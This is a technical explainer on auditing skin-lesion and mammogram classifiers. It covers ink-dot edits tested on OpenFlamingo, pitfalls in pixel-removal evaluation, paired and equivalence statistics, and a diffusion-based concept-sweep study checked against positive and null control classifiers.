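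An edit can raise the log-probability of "malignant" without favouring that diagnosis over "benign". The auditor can also rule out this explanation without new pictures, by subtracting the log-probability of "benign" from that of "malignant". This gives the log-odds of "malignant" against "benign", which rise only if the edit favours "malignant".

### Contrast on light and dark skin

Janizek and colleagues used the same purple for the dots on both skin types, so the dots' contrast with the skin differed. If the light skin has a luminance of 0.50 and the dark skin 0.06, the dots are 93% darker than the light skin but only 45% darker than the dark skin.

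To match the contrast, the auditor could use a paler purple on the light skin, with a luminance of about 0.275. Darkening the dots on the dark skin instead would require a luminance of about 0.004, which is practically black, with hardly any visible purple. But the paler purple is also a different colour from the original, so the best solution is probably to draw dots at several contrasts on both skin types and compare the effects where the contrasts are equal.

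Low visibility can't explain why the dots had no detectable effect on light skin with the in-context prompt. The dots stand out more on light skin than on dark skin, and they raised the score on light skin with the zero-shot prompt, so the model could detect them.

Contrast could still distort the comparison in other ways. For example, dots that contrast strongly with the skin may look pasted on, and fainter ones may pass for part of it. The auditor should therefore measure the luminance of every generated image, because requesting "Fitzpatrick type V" doesn't guarantee a particular shade.

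### Pictures unlike the training data

OpenFlamingo's training data probably contains very little that resembles four flat discs on skin without a lesion. An object can change a model's output just because it is unfamiliar, which is probably why pasted patches affected even the classifier that Nauta and colleagues had retrained without patches.

When researchers test a saliency map by deleting the pixels it ranks highest, they have to replace those pixels with something, and the replacement may itself change the network's prediction. Researchers have struggled with this problem for years.

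Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. They tested a network that recognised everyday objects with 76.68% accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a fixed average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects had therefore survived, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

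ROAR (remove and retrain) deletes the pixels that an explanation map ranks highest from both the training and test images, then trains a new network from scratch. If accuracy still falls sharply, the deleted pixels must have carried information that the remaining ones did not. By this test, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation were no better than random at finding important pixels.

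ROAR has limited use in auditing a particular classifier because, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the retrained network is not the one that produced the map. The retrained network's accuracy depends on how much information about the class remains in the altered images. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) makes this point in terms of information theory. If an auditor erased all ink from the training photographs and retrained OpenFlamingo, the result would show whether ink is useful for diagnosing those photographs, but not whether the original model uses it.

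The fill used to cover part of an image can also resemble a particular class. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares in photographs and found that a standard convolutional network started to predict mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons, whether the squares covered important, unimportant or random regions. They then tested LIME, an attribution method that covers parts of the image, with eight fill colours. Explanations of the same image made with different colours agreed hardly more than random ones would have.

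Jain and colleagues avoided the problem with vision transformers, which process an image as a set of small patches and can leave some of them out. If the model's image encoder is a transformer, an auditor could use this method to remove real ink from a photograph, but not to add ink to clean skin. Removing the ink would also remove any skin in the same patches.

Making the filling hard to notice is an alternative to retraining that takes less computation. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) proposed ROAD (remove and debias), which replaces each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where several neighbouring pixels are missing, the method solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little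 noise so that a network can't learn to recognise the smooth filling.

ROAD also addresses a subtler fault in ROAR. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, and a good saliency map marks the object. Deleting the marked pixels leaves a grey hole where the object was, so a retrained network can still get every answer correct from the hole's position. ROAR would then give the map a bad score because accuracy did not fall.

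Rong and colleagues found this leak in practice. They trained a network on only the shapes of the deleted regions, and it picked the correct class out of ten almost 80% of the time. A network given the full images was correct 85% of the time.

The neighbour-based filling also made the results more consistent. A good map should score well whether researchers delete its highest-ranked or lowest-ranked pixels first. The correlation between the rankings of eight attribution methods under these two tests was −0.01 with a fixed fill colour and 0.61 with the neighbour-based filling. Retraining now made little difference to the rankings, so Rong and colleagues dropped it, which cut computing time by about 99%.

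The choice of fill still matters. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) recounts an earlier study in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the fill colour, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two different perturbations for this reason. Another precaution is to delete the same amount of the input at random and compare the results, as *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) does. Jaheen similarly subtracted the effect of filling same-shaped regions elsewhere in the breast.

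When an edit adds purple dots to bare skin, green dots can serve as a sham control. They look about as strange there as the purple ones, so subtracting their effect from that of the purple dots should remove most of the effect due to strangeness. The two colours must appear in the same places because the position of an edit can also carry information, as it did in ROAR.

### Changing the feature by degrees

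A comparison of pictures with and without dots gives only two points on what may be a curve. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, instead change a property of one image in small, equal steps and run the classifier at every step. They summarise the result as the expected property gradient magnitude:

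E[ |∇ₓF(Iₓ)| ] ≈ (1/N) Σₓ |∇ₓF(Iₓ)|

Here x is the strength of the property, Iₓ is the image at that strength, F is the classifier's output and N is the number of steps. The gradient ∇ₓF is the rate at which the output changes as x increases, estimated from neighbouring images in the series. A value of 0.01 means the output moves by an average of one percentage point per step.

With only two images, one with the property and one without, the formula reduces to the absolute difference between their scores. With more images, it can detect effects that a two-image comparison misses. Suppose an auditor draws dots at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% opacity, and the probability of "malignant" is 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The first and last images have the same score, so comparing only those two suggests that the dots have no effect, but the average absolute change between neighbouring images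 is 0.10.

Penzel and Denzler applied this to the coloured patches in photographs of children's moles. They trained four kinds of network to distinguish moles from melanomas. Half of the mole photographs in the biased training set contained patches, and none in the unbiased set did. They also tested networks trained only on everyday photographs. They chose ten melanoma images and gradually blended five different patches into each. The table gives the average change in output per step, in percentage points.

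| Network | Unbiased skin images | Biased skin images | Everyday photographs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.061 | 0.531 | 0.062 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.018 | 0.495 | 0.066 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.001 | 0.519 | 0.081 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.016 | 0.208 | 0.129 |

The patches had a much larger effect on every network trained on biased images. On average, they changed the diagnosis from melanoma to mole in the three convolutional networks but not in the transformer ViT-B/16. The bias was much less apparent from accuracy on test images without patches, where the biased networks scored only 2 to 4 percentage points lower than the unbiased ones.

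The unbiased networks barely reacted to the patches, even though their training set contained none. This seems to conflict with Nauta and colleagues, whose retrained classifier did react. The choice of images may explain part of the difference, because Penzel and Denzler used only melanomas that both the biased and the unbiased networks had classified correctly. These melanomas are likely to be clear cases, on which an unfamiliar patch has less influence. An auditor who wants to know how much an edit matters in general should not select images by the classifier's answers.

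The networks with only general training mostly reacted more than the unbiased skin networks. Penzel and Denzler suggest that these networks had learned to respond to colour because it is useful for recognising everyday objects. OpenFlamingo is also a general-purpose model and may respond to bright or unusual colours for the same reason, without having learned anything about surgical ink.

The property gradient adds up absolute changes in the scores, so it ignores their direction and is positive even for random noise. The auditor should also plot the scores to see the direction. To check for noise, Penzel and Denzler shuffle the scores 10,000 times and compare the value for the original order with the values for the shuffled ones.

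This test is almost too sensitive, because a network's output usually changes smoothly as the image changes, and even a nearly flat smooth curve looks very different from a shuffled one. In an experiment with cats and dogs, darkening the background had a statistically significant effect on all three networks, including one whose output moved by only 0.006 percentage points per step. The test can show that the output changes with the property in that image, but the auditor still has to judge whether the effect is large enough to matter.

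In the dot experiment, varying the dots' colour would be more informative than varying their opacity. The auditor could change the dots from green to purple in ten steps while keeping their luminance constant. Every picture would then contain four equally dark dots, so the mere presence of an object could not explain a steady rise in the score.

### Pairs and copies

Generated skin patches differ in lighting, texture and shade, so the model's scores will differ even before any edit. The auditor can remove this variation by subtracting each base image's score from the score of its edited version. The average of these differences equals the difference between the two group averages, but its standard error is usually much smaller than it would be with unpaired images.

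Suppose an auditor scores ten base images with and without dots. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 in both conditions, and the correlation between the two scores for the same image is 0.9. The standard error of the effect is 0.22 if the auditor treats the edited and unedited images as separate groups, but 0.07 if the auditor pairs them. An effect of 0.2 would be hard to distinguish from noise in the first analysis but clear in the second.

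Pairing works only if the two pictures are identical apart from the edit. Janizek and colleagues made ten copies of each picture with small random rotations, shifts and crops. The edited and unedited versions of each copy need the same rotation, shift and crop, or the mismatch will add noise to the difference in predictions. The auditor should also check that these changes haven't removed any dots at the edge of the picture.

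The copies create a problem of their own, because ten copies of one image are not ten images. If a particular skin patch happens to make the model sensitive to dots, all ten copies will probably show it. For n base images with m copies each, the effective sample size is

n_eff = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the effects measured on two copies of the same image. With ten images, ten copies and a correlation of 0.8, this gives 100/8.2, or about 12. The 100 rows in the spreadsheet therefore carry about as much information as 12 independent images. Even a thousand copies of each image would raise the figure only to 12.5. An analysis that treated the 100 rows as independent would make the standard error almost three times too small.

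Janizek and colleagues estimated their standard errors by bootstrapping the difference between the group averages. They don't report how many base images they used or whether their resampling kept pairs and copies together. Ignoring the pairs would make the standard errors too large and ignoring the copies would make them too small, so the published ones could be wrong in either direction.

The auditor averages the differences across all copies of a base image, which leaves one number per image, and then resamples the images. Jaheen likewise resampled patients instead of individual mammogram views, because several views often came from the same woman.

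The in-context prompt adds another source of variation. Each prompt contained 16 labelled photographs, 4 malignant and 12 benign. If one of the benign photographs shows ink, the model may treat ink as harmless for the rest of the prompt. A result from one set of examples may therefore not hold for another, however many skin patches the auditor uses. The experiment needs several sets of examples, and the bootstrap should resample the sets too.

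### The difference between skin types

Janizek and colleagues conclude that the in-context examples removed the effect of ink on light skin but not on dark skin. As with the concept scores, finding a significant effect in one group but not the other doesn't show that the effect differs between them.

For example, suppose that with the in-context prompt the dots raise the score by 0.30 on dark skin and by 0.18 on light skin, each with a standard error of 0.12. The effect on dark skin is significant, at 2.5 standard errors from zero, but the effect on light skin, at 1.5, is not. The difference between the two effects is 0.12 with a standard error of 0.17, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.45. These data are compatible with the dots having the same effect on both skin types, or a larger effect on light skin.

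Statisticians call such a difference between effects an interaction, and the auditor has to test it directly. The claim about examples involves four effects of the dots, one for each combination of skin type and prompt:

(dark, in-context − dark, zero-shot) − (light, in-context − light, zero-shot)

If the examples reduced the effect on light skin more than on dark skin, this number should be positive. The auditor can run each base image with both prompts, calculate how much its dot effect changes, and compare the average change between light and dark skin. The comparison between prompts is paired, but the comparison between skin types is not, because a generated patch of light skin has no matching patch of dark skin. A renderer such as the one built by Sizikova and colleagues could in principle provide a match.

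Jaheen's mammogram audit shows why a difference between subgroups needs its own test. Among cancers that appeared as solid masses, Grad-CAM's peaks missed 12.0 more lesions per 100 in dense breasts than in other breasts, with a confidence interval from 3.0 to 19.3. Among cancers that appeared as calcium specks, every interval included zero. The interaction test gave a p-value of 0.053 after correction for multiple tests, so the evidence that the effect of density differs between the two types of cancer was only borderline, too weak to conclude that the effect is limited to masses.

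Whether an interaction appears can also depend on the scale. If dots raise the probability of "malignant" from 0.10 to 0.20 on dark skin and from 0.30 to 0.40 on light skin, both increases are 0.10, so there is no interaction in probability. But the log-probability rises by 0.69 on dark skin and by 0.29 on light skin, which looks like a large interaction. The auditor should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results and report whether the conclusion holds on another scale. The choice matters less for the claim that dots have no effect at all on light skin, because an unchanged score is unchanged on every scale.

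### Testing for no effect

A claim of no effect needs its own test, because a non-significant result may only mean that the experiment was too small. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. The auditor first sets a margin, then sees whether the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely inside it. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the usual 5% level, one against each end of the margin.

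Suppose the margin for a negligible effect is ±0.10 in log-odds, which would move a probability of 0.50 by about 0.025. If the estimated effect is 0.02 with a standard error of 0.04, the 90% interval runs from −0.05 to 0.09, and the auditor can conclude that any effect is negligible. If the standard error is 0.12, the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.22. The effect is not significant in either case, but the second interval extends past the margin in both directions, so the auditor can't tell whether the effect is negligible.

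Jaheen tested whether the maps highlighted the lesion about as strongly in dense breasts as in other breasts, with an equivalence margin of ±0.5 bits. After adjustment for the kinds of cancer in each group, the difference was −0.15 bits for Grad-CAM and 0.10 bits for Integrated Gradients, and both passed the equivalence test. The difference in the classifiers' AUC was −0.065, outside the margin of ±0.05, so he could not show that their accuracy was equivalent in the two groups.

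The main difficulty is choosing the margin. The auditor should base it on the smallest effect that would worry a clinician, or on a fraction of the effect with the zero-shot prompt. The auditor has to fix the margin before running the experiment, because one chosen afterwards can make almost any result look like no effect.

A narrow margin also requires many images. If the effect varies between base images with a standard deviation of 0.3 and its true average is zero, an auditor needs about 100 images to have a 90% chance of passing the test with a margin of ±0.10. With ten images, the auditor would almost certainly fail, no matter how many copies of each were used.

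### A stronger version of the experiment

The protocol below keeps the basic design of Janizek and colleagues and adds the missing controls. Its numbers are reasonable starting points that a small pilot could improve.

1. **Base images.** Generate 100 lesion-free patches for each skin type, using at least two image generators. Measure the luminance of each patch and discard any with visible marks. Make no extra copies.
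2. **Edits.** Make eight versions of each patch: one unedited, three with purple dots at different contrasts, three with green dots at the same contrasts, and one with purple pen lines that cover the same area as the dots. Put the dots in the same places each time and define their size as a share of the picture. Four dots with a radius of 30 pixels cover 23% of a picture 224 pixels wide and high, but only about 1% of one measuring 1,024 by 1,024.
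3. **Prompts.** Run every version with the zero-shot prompt and with ten different sets of labelled examples. Record which examples contain ink.
4. **Score.** Use the log-odds of "malignant" against "benign", and save both log-probabilities.
5. **Main comparison.** For each patch, subtract the score with green dots from the score with purple dots at the same contrast. Test whether the examples change this difference by different amounts on light and dark skin. Write down this comparison, the scale and the contrast level before the first run.
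6. **Predicted null.** Fix an equivalence margin in advance and apply it to the purple-minus-green difference on light skin with the in-context prompt.
7. **Uncertainty.** Bootstrap whole patches and whole sets of examples, and correct the p-values of any secondary comparisons for the number of tests.
8. **Lesions.** Repeat the edits on photographs of real lesions, with the marks placed on the surrounding skin.
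9. **Known answers.** Run the same pictures through classifiers that are known to use ink and through null classifiers, which had no real signal to learn.

Steps 1 to 3 require 17,600 runs of the model (200 patches × 8 versions × 11 prompts). Janizek and colleagues ran their experiment on a single graphics card, and the larger version should also be feasible with a model of this size.

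## Testing the test on classifiers with known answers

A test that edits images can mislead because the edit may change more than the named feature, or because the statistics may flag an effect that almost any network would show. Researchers can find such faults by running the test on classifiers for which they already know the answer. A positive control classifier has learned to detect one known feature, so a working test should identify that feature. A null classifier is trained on shuffled labels, so any effect the test finds in it can't be due to what melanomas look like.

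Earlier checks of this kind mostly used artificial signals. Kim and colleagues wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on sets with different shares of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions. A network that stayed accurate must have used the picture, and the TCAV scores mostly matched these results. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) compared a network trained to name objects with one trained to name scenes. A dog in the picture should matter less for naming the scene. More recently, the benchmark for Visual Concept Ranking used drawn rectangles and circles. But adding a caption is much easier than changing one structure inside a mole, so these checks provide little evidence about tests of the features that dermatologists use.

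In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) built controls for those features and used them to check their own interventional test and to compare it with TCAV.

### Seven adjustable concepts

The features come from the seven-point checklist, which dermatologists use to score dermoscopic images:

- pigment network, a mesh of brown lines
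- blue-whitish veil, a hazy blue-white area
- vascular structures, or visible blood vessels
- pigmentation, meaning solid patches of pigment
- streaks
- dots and globules
- regression structures, pale or greyish areas where part of the lesion has faded (no relation to statistical regression)

Rahman and colleagues trained a diffusion model on images from ISIC 2020, a collection of 33,126 dermoscopic images that includes 584 melanomas. The model has seven inputs, which they call knobs, one for each concept. Each knob takes a number between 0 and 1. For pigmentation, 0 means absent, 0.5 means regular and 1 means irregular.

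ISIC 2020 has no expert labels for these concepts, so Rahman and colleagues used a labelling model trained on Derm7pt, a smaller collection with expert labels, to estimate the seven numbers for every image. They separately trained a second network, the checking model, on the same collection to read the concepts in the generated images. On 200 images from another hospital, the checking model recognised veil, streaks and regression structures well (AUC 0.84 to 0.92), but it barely distinguished an atypical pigment network from a typical one (AUC 0.58).

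To test a classifier, they take the seven numbers of a real image, hold six fixed and sweep the other from 0 to 1. Every image in a sweep starts from the same random noise, so the lesion should stay much the same. The effect is the classifier's melanoma logit at 1 minus its melanoma logit at 0, averaged over 64 sweeps. They ran the sweeps from four starting points, or bases. Two used the numbers of real benign and real melanoma images. The other two were artificial prototypes with extreme values, which produced much less realistic images, so the main results come from the first two.

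They also had to control the colour. At first, about four in five of the prototype images had an average colour outside the range that covers 99% of real images. The cause was the starting noise, whose average red, green and blue values largely determined the average colour of the finished picture (R² = 0.90). Rahman and colleagues fitted this relation as

colour = W m + b

where m holds the three averages of the noise. They then drew a target colour from real images, solved for m and shifted the noise to match. The share of images with unrealistic colours fell to between 6.6% and 13.3%. During a sweep, the colour target stays the same.

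### Cross-talk between the knobs

Turning the pigmentation knob from 0 to 1 raised the checking model's reading for pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations, as measured on real images. It also raised the readings for streaks by 3.2 and blue-whitish veil by 7.2. This is cross-talk, in which a knob for one concept changes others. The regression knob raised the veil reading by 2.2, and the vascular knob lowered the pigment network reading by 1.1. Concept vectors can have a similar fault, which *Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls entanglement.

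The 7.2 may look worse than it is. The labelling model's values for veil are close to zero for almost every image in ISIC 2020. If the checking model's readings are also close together, their standard deviation is small, and a modest amount of veil would equal many standard deviations.

Rahman and colleagues call a knob target-dominant if it raises the reading for its own concept more than any of the other six knobs does. This definition compares knobs with each other, so the pigmentation knob qualifies even though it changes veil more than pigmentation. The knobs for pigment network, vascular structures and regression structures also qualified with all four bases, but the other three did not.

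Part of the cause may be classifier-free guidance, a standard way of making a diffusion model follow its instructions more closely. At each step, the model predicts the noise in the image once with the concept numbers and once without, then exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = (1 − ω) × prediction without concepts + ω × prediction with concepts

Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, showed that using a single weight ω for all attributes can strengthen ones that should stay the same. When they changed breast density in a mammogram, more of the circular skin markers appeared. When they changed the patient's sex in chest X-rays, ordinary single-weight guidance raised a classifier's AUC for detecting other attributes by 10.7 percentage points. Using separate weights for the changed and unchanged attributes cut that increase to 0.6 points.

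Rahman and colleagues used ordinary guidance with ω = 3.5 and did not test whether it caused their cross-talk. Guidance probably isn't the whole explanation. Both ends of a sweep use the same weight, so at the first step guidance multiplies the difference between them by 3.5. It would therefore magnify any veil that the pigmentation knob adds, but the link between the two concepts must already be in the model, most likely because heavy pigmentation and veil often occur together in the training images.

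### A positive control that learned the wrong feature

Before running the test, Rahman and colleagues wrote a pass rule into their code. For each positive control, the knob for the target concept had to have the largest positive and significant effect with at least three of the four bases. A null classifier's largest effect also had to be less than a quarter of the typical largest effect for real melanoma classifiers.

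Two classifiers served as positive controls, one for pigmentation and one for blue-whitish veil. Each learned to separate the quarter of training images with the highest value for its concept from the quarter with the lowest. The pigmentation control passed with all four bases, but the veil control failed with all four, which made the test invalid under its own rule.

The veil control was largely at fault. Only 41 of the 33,126 images have a veil value of 0.5 or more, and the median is 0.0004, so the "high" quarter consisted mostly of images with hardly any veil. The two groups differed by 0.33 standard deviations in veil, but by 1.22 in vascular structures and by 1.12 in pigment network, in the opposite direction. A network trained to separate them could do so better using blood vessels than veil. The vascular and pigmentation knobs each raised the network's logit by 4.9, compared with 1.2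 for the veil knob.

So the test result may have been correct about what the control had learned. It's hard to be sure, because the veil knob is not target-dominant and would probably have performed poorly even with a perfect control. TCAV passed the same veil control, but only because its example images came from the same labels and had the same imbalance.

### Matching the images one to one

Rahman and colleagues then built better controls for the four concepts with target-dominant knobs. They matched each image that had a high value for the target concept to a low-value image with the same diagnosis and similar values for the other six concepts, and discarded images without a close match. On average, paired images differed by 2.14 to 4.17 standard deviations in the target concept and by at most 0.158 in any other, so the other six concepts provide little useful information to a network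 trained on these pairs.

They trained four controls for each concept, three with the convolutional network ResNet-50 and one with the transformer ViT-B/16. The test recovered the target in all 16 controls. For three of the regression controls, it recovered the target with only three of the four bases, because the vascular knob had a slightly larger effect than the target's knob with the benign base.

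The labelling model had supplied the values both for training the diffusion model and for choosing the pairs, so its mistakes could go undetected. If it mistook brown hair for pigment network, the knob would add hair, the control would learn to detect hair, and the test would still pass. Rahman and colleagues therefore built a second set of controls with labels from the checking model. This gave 154 training pairs for pigment network, 190 for vascular structures, 109 for pigmentation and only 37 for regression structures. They had set a minimum of 50 in advance, so they could not test regression structures. The test recovered the target in all 12 of the other controls.

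The score of 28 out of 28 overstates the evidence. Each concept's four controls learned from the same pairs, so they are nearly copies of one another, and Rahman and colleagues count concepts instead of controls. By that count, the test passed for three concepts with both sets of labels and for a fourth with one set. The two sets of labels aren't fully independent either, since both models learned from Derm7pt and may share its errors.

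### The comparison with concept scores

Rahman and colleagues ran three other methods on the first set of matched controls. Two were versions of TCAV, one their own and the other from Captum, a widely used software library. The third was a regression that predicts a classifier's logit on a real image from the checking model's readings and the image's average colour.

| Method | Matched controls recovered | Agreement between networks that differ only in random seed |
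|---|---|---|
| Concept sweeps | 16 of 16 | 0.88 |
| TCAV, their version | 11 of 16 | 0.32 |
| TCAV, Captum | 0 of 3 | 0.21 |
| Regression on readings | 16 of 16 | 0.98 |

The last column gives the average rank correlation between the concept effects of two networks. By this measure, the TCAV results depended heavily on the random seed used in training.

The comparison is somewhat uneven. TCAV had to rank the target first in six of eight settings, while Captum had to do so in three of four. Captum ran with its default settings on only three of the matched controls. Their own version of TCAV passed for three of the four concepts, so pigmentation accounts for the difference from the sweeps.

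The regression's perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems. Like other methods based on correlation, the regression can confuse concepts that occur together, but the controls did little to test for this because the matching had removed most such correlations from their training images.

### Why last-layer scores are 0 or 1

Of the scores from Captum, 95.8% were exactly 0 or exactly 1. This follows from the definition of TCAV. In ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, another convolutional network in the study, only averaging over positions and a weighted sum come after the last layer that Rahman and colleagues tested. If a holds the averaged activations, the logit is

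logit = w · a + b

The gradient of this logit is w for every image. TCAV takes the dot product of the gradient with the concept vector v and reports the share of images for which the product is positive. Here the product is w · v for every image, so it is positive for all of them or for none. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) states this as a theorem.

Rahman and colleagues averaged 20 runs with different example images, which can hide the problem. A score of 0.60 at such a layer means that the dot product was positive in 12 of the 20 runs, but it looks as if the concept mattered for 60% of the images.

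The scores are also unstable for concepts that hardly matter. If w · v is 0.01 in one run and −0.01 in the next, the score drops from 1 to 0. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) shows that more example images don't fix this, because a better estimate of a value near zero can still be positive or negative. It suggests replacing the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve, which in its simplest form would give 0.504 and 0.496 instead of 1 and 0. Visual Concept Ranking doesn't count signs, so its scores don't jump like this.

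Aslam and colleagues welcome the theorem because it lets one dot product replace a gradient calculation for every image. They found that last-layer scores mostly agreed with those from the few layers before, including in melanoma classifiers, and recommend using the last layer as a stand-in. Rahman and colleagues' results give reason for caution. They divided the largest TCAV effect for a null classifier, which had not learned about melanoma, by the typical largest effect for melanoma classifiers. The ratio was 0.65 in the middle layers and 0.90 in the last ones, where TCAV barely distinguished the two kinds of classifier. Aslam and colleagues compute the concept vector differently, which may help, but agreement between layers doesn't show that any layer's scores are right.

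Saturation can explain at most one of the five matched controls that TCAV missed, because the other four were the transformers. TCAV may have missed those four because Rahman and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens. After its last block, ViT-B/16 computes its answer from a single token, so the concept vector at that layer mostly describes activations that can no longer affect the output.

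Captum 0.9.0 also misreports how accurately a concept vector separates its examples. Rahman and colleagues got an accuracy of 0.5, the level of chance, even for two perfectly separable sets. The error does not affect the vectors, but an auditor who relied on this accuracy would discard good ones.

### Eighteen null classifiers

The first null classifier met the limit of 0.25 when effects were measured in raw logits, but exceeded it when Rahman and colleagues divided every classifier's effects by the standard deviation of its logits. Its largest raw effect was 0.091 logits, against a median of 3.99 for the melanoma classifiers, a ratio of 0.023. But its logits hardly varied. Their standard deviation on real images was 0.12, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the melanoma classifiers trained on ISIC 2020, so 0.091 was quite a large effect relative to that spread. Dividing by the standard deviation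 raised the ratio to 0.47.

They then trained 17 more null classifiers, each with a different shuffle of the labels. Across all 18, the statistical test flagged 13% of the combinations of knob and base as positive and significant. If the null classifiers had not responded to the knobs at all, it should have flagged no more than about 2.5%.

This happens because the test treats each sweep as separate evidence, although all the sweeps go through the same network. The null classifiers started from networks that had been trained on everyday photographs and already responded to colour and texture. If training on shuffled labels happens to make a network score dark images slightly higher, its score will rise slightly in almost every sweep that darkens the lesion, and the p-value will be tiny. The effect is real for that network but unrelated to melanoma.

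Ranking the knobs by effect doesn't solve the problem. Pigmentation had the largest effect in 11 of the 18 null classifiers. Four of the 18 would have passed as positive controls for pigmentation under the rule Rahman and colleagues used, and one would have passed for pigment network. A single pigmentation control that passes by rank is therefore weak evidence, because about one in five null classifiers would pass too.

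Rahman and colleagues found a better criterion in a standardised margin:

margin = (effect of the target knob − largest effect of any other knob) / standard deviation of the classifier's logits

They calculate the margin for both realistic bases and keep the smaller value. Suppose the target knob raises a control's logit by 6.0, the next-best knob raises it by 2.0, and the control's logits have a standard deviation of 4.0. The margin is (6.0 − 2.0) / 4.0 = 1.0. A null classifier with effects of 0.05 and 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.12 might pass by rank, but its margin is only 0.08.

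All eight pigment-network controls, all eight vascular controls and seven of the eight pigmentation controls had higher margins than every null classifier. Three pigmentation controls had looked weak, with effects of only 0.3 to 0.9 logits, but their logits varied little, so their margins were 0.63 to 0.99. The regression controls had passed by rank, but the target knob had hardly any lead over the next one, and their margins were between −0.06 and 0.04. Rahman and colleagues devised the margin after seeing the results, so it still needs to be confirmed on new controls.

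### What the melanoma classifiers responded to

The pigmentation sweep raised the melanoma logit in all 15 classifiers trained on ISIC 2020, by 3.12 on average, which is enough to raise a melanoma probability from 0.10 to 0.72. The 15 classifiers covered three network designs, each trained with five random seeds. In 12 of them, pigmentation had the largest effect of the four target-dominant knobs. The sweep also raised the logit in all six classifiers trained on HAM10000, another collection of dermoscopic images, by 4.01 on average.

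The comparison with the null classifiers used the first six ISIC 2020 classifiers.

| Knob | Six ISIC 2020 classifiers (logits) | The same, in standard deviations of each classifier's logits | 95th percentile of the null classifiers (standard deviations) | Six HAM10000 classifiers (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigmentation | +2.77 | 1.01 | 0.88 | +4.01 |
| Regression structures | +2.17 | 0.78 | 0.43 | +0.53 |
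| Vascular structures | +0.29 | 0.11 | 0.05 | −1.08 |

The average pigmentation effect was about four times the null average of 0.23 but only slightly above the null's 95th percentile, so a few null classifiers must have responded strongly too. With 18 null classifiers, the smallest possible p-value is 1/19, or 0.053, so the comparison can't reach the usual 5% level however large the effect is.

The effect of regression structures did not carry over to the second collection, HAM10000, where the confidence interval was above zero for only one of the six classifiers. The controls for this concept also had margins near zero, so there is little reason to believe that melanoma classifiers in general respond to regression structures.

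Because of the cross-talk, the pigmentation result might be a response to veil. To check, Rahman and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the change in a classifier's logit from the changes in the seven readings and in average colour. The change in veil accounted for only 3% to 18% of the pigmentation effect. In 31 sweeps where pigmentation was the reading that rose most, the logit went up in all six classifiers. Veil is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the measured changes explained only 10% to 29% of the variance in the logit change, so unmeasured features could account for much of the rest.

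Colour accounted for 0.38 to 1.40 logits of the pigmentation effect, about as much as the pigmentation reading itself. The sweeps must therefore have changed the average colour, even though the colour target stayed fixed. Darker images also raised the melanoma logit when Rahman and colleagues changed only the colour target. This fits the audit by DeGrave and colleagues, in which dermatologists saw classifiers respond to dark lesions. DeGrave told the Allen School that the overall darkness of the image also influenced one of those classifiers.

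Cross-talk can also hide an effect. The vascular sweep barely changed the ISIC 2020 classifiers' outputs, even though the same regression attributed a rise of 0.40 to 1.25 logits to the vessels. The knob also weakened other concepts, which caused a fall of 0.12 to 0.77 logits that partly cancelled the rise. An auditor who looked only at the total would have missed the classifiers' response to blood vessels.

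On real images, the coefficient for regression structures was negative for all six ISIC 2020 classifiers, but the sweep raised all six scores. Correlated concepts could have reversed the sign on real images, or cross-talk could have reversed it in the sweep. Rahman and colleagues could not determine which happened.

### How far the results go

The images were only 128 by 128 pixels, which is coarse for features such as fine vessels or the lines of a pigment network. No dermatologist checked that turning up a knob produced the structure it was named after. The checklist counts an atypical pigment network as a major sign of melanoma and irregular pigmentation as a minor one, but the classifiers responded strongly to pigmentation and hardly at all to pigment network. The classifiers could be at fault, or the knob may never have produced a network that an expert would call atypical.

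Almost every label in the study came from a model. The Derm7pt labels behind those models are also limited, because 30.3% of Derm7pt images have the same seven concept labels as an image with a different diagnosis. The HAM10000 classifiers were used to test whether the findings hold for other training data, but the sweep images came from the same generator, so any fault in it would affect both sets of results.

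Rahman and colleagues fixed each pass rule before the run that tested it, but they wrote the rules for matched controls after the first rule had failed. They didn't register any of the rules externally. They added the standardised margins, the division by each classifier's standard deviation in the first null comparison, and the analysis of cross-talk after they had the results. They report all of this, including the failed rule.

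### Controls for the ink experiment

An auditor could build similar controls for the purple dots. The positive control would be a copy of OpenFlamingo fine-tuned to detect surgical ink, using pairs of photographs with and without ink, matched on diagnosis, skin type, body site and the presence of a ruler. Drawing the dots on generated skin should then raise this copy's score for "ink". If it doesn't, the dots are a poor imitation of ink, at least for this model.

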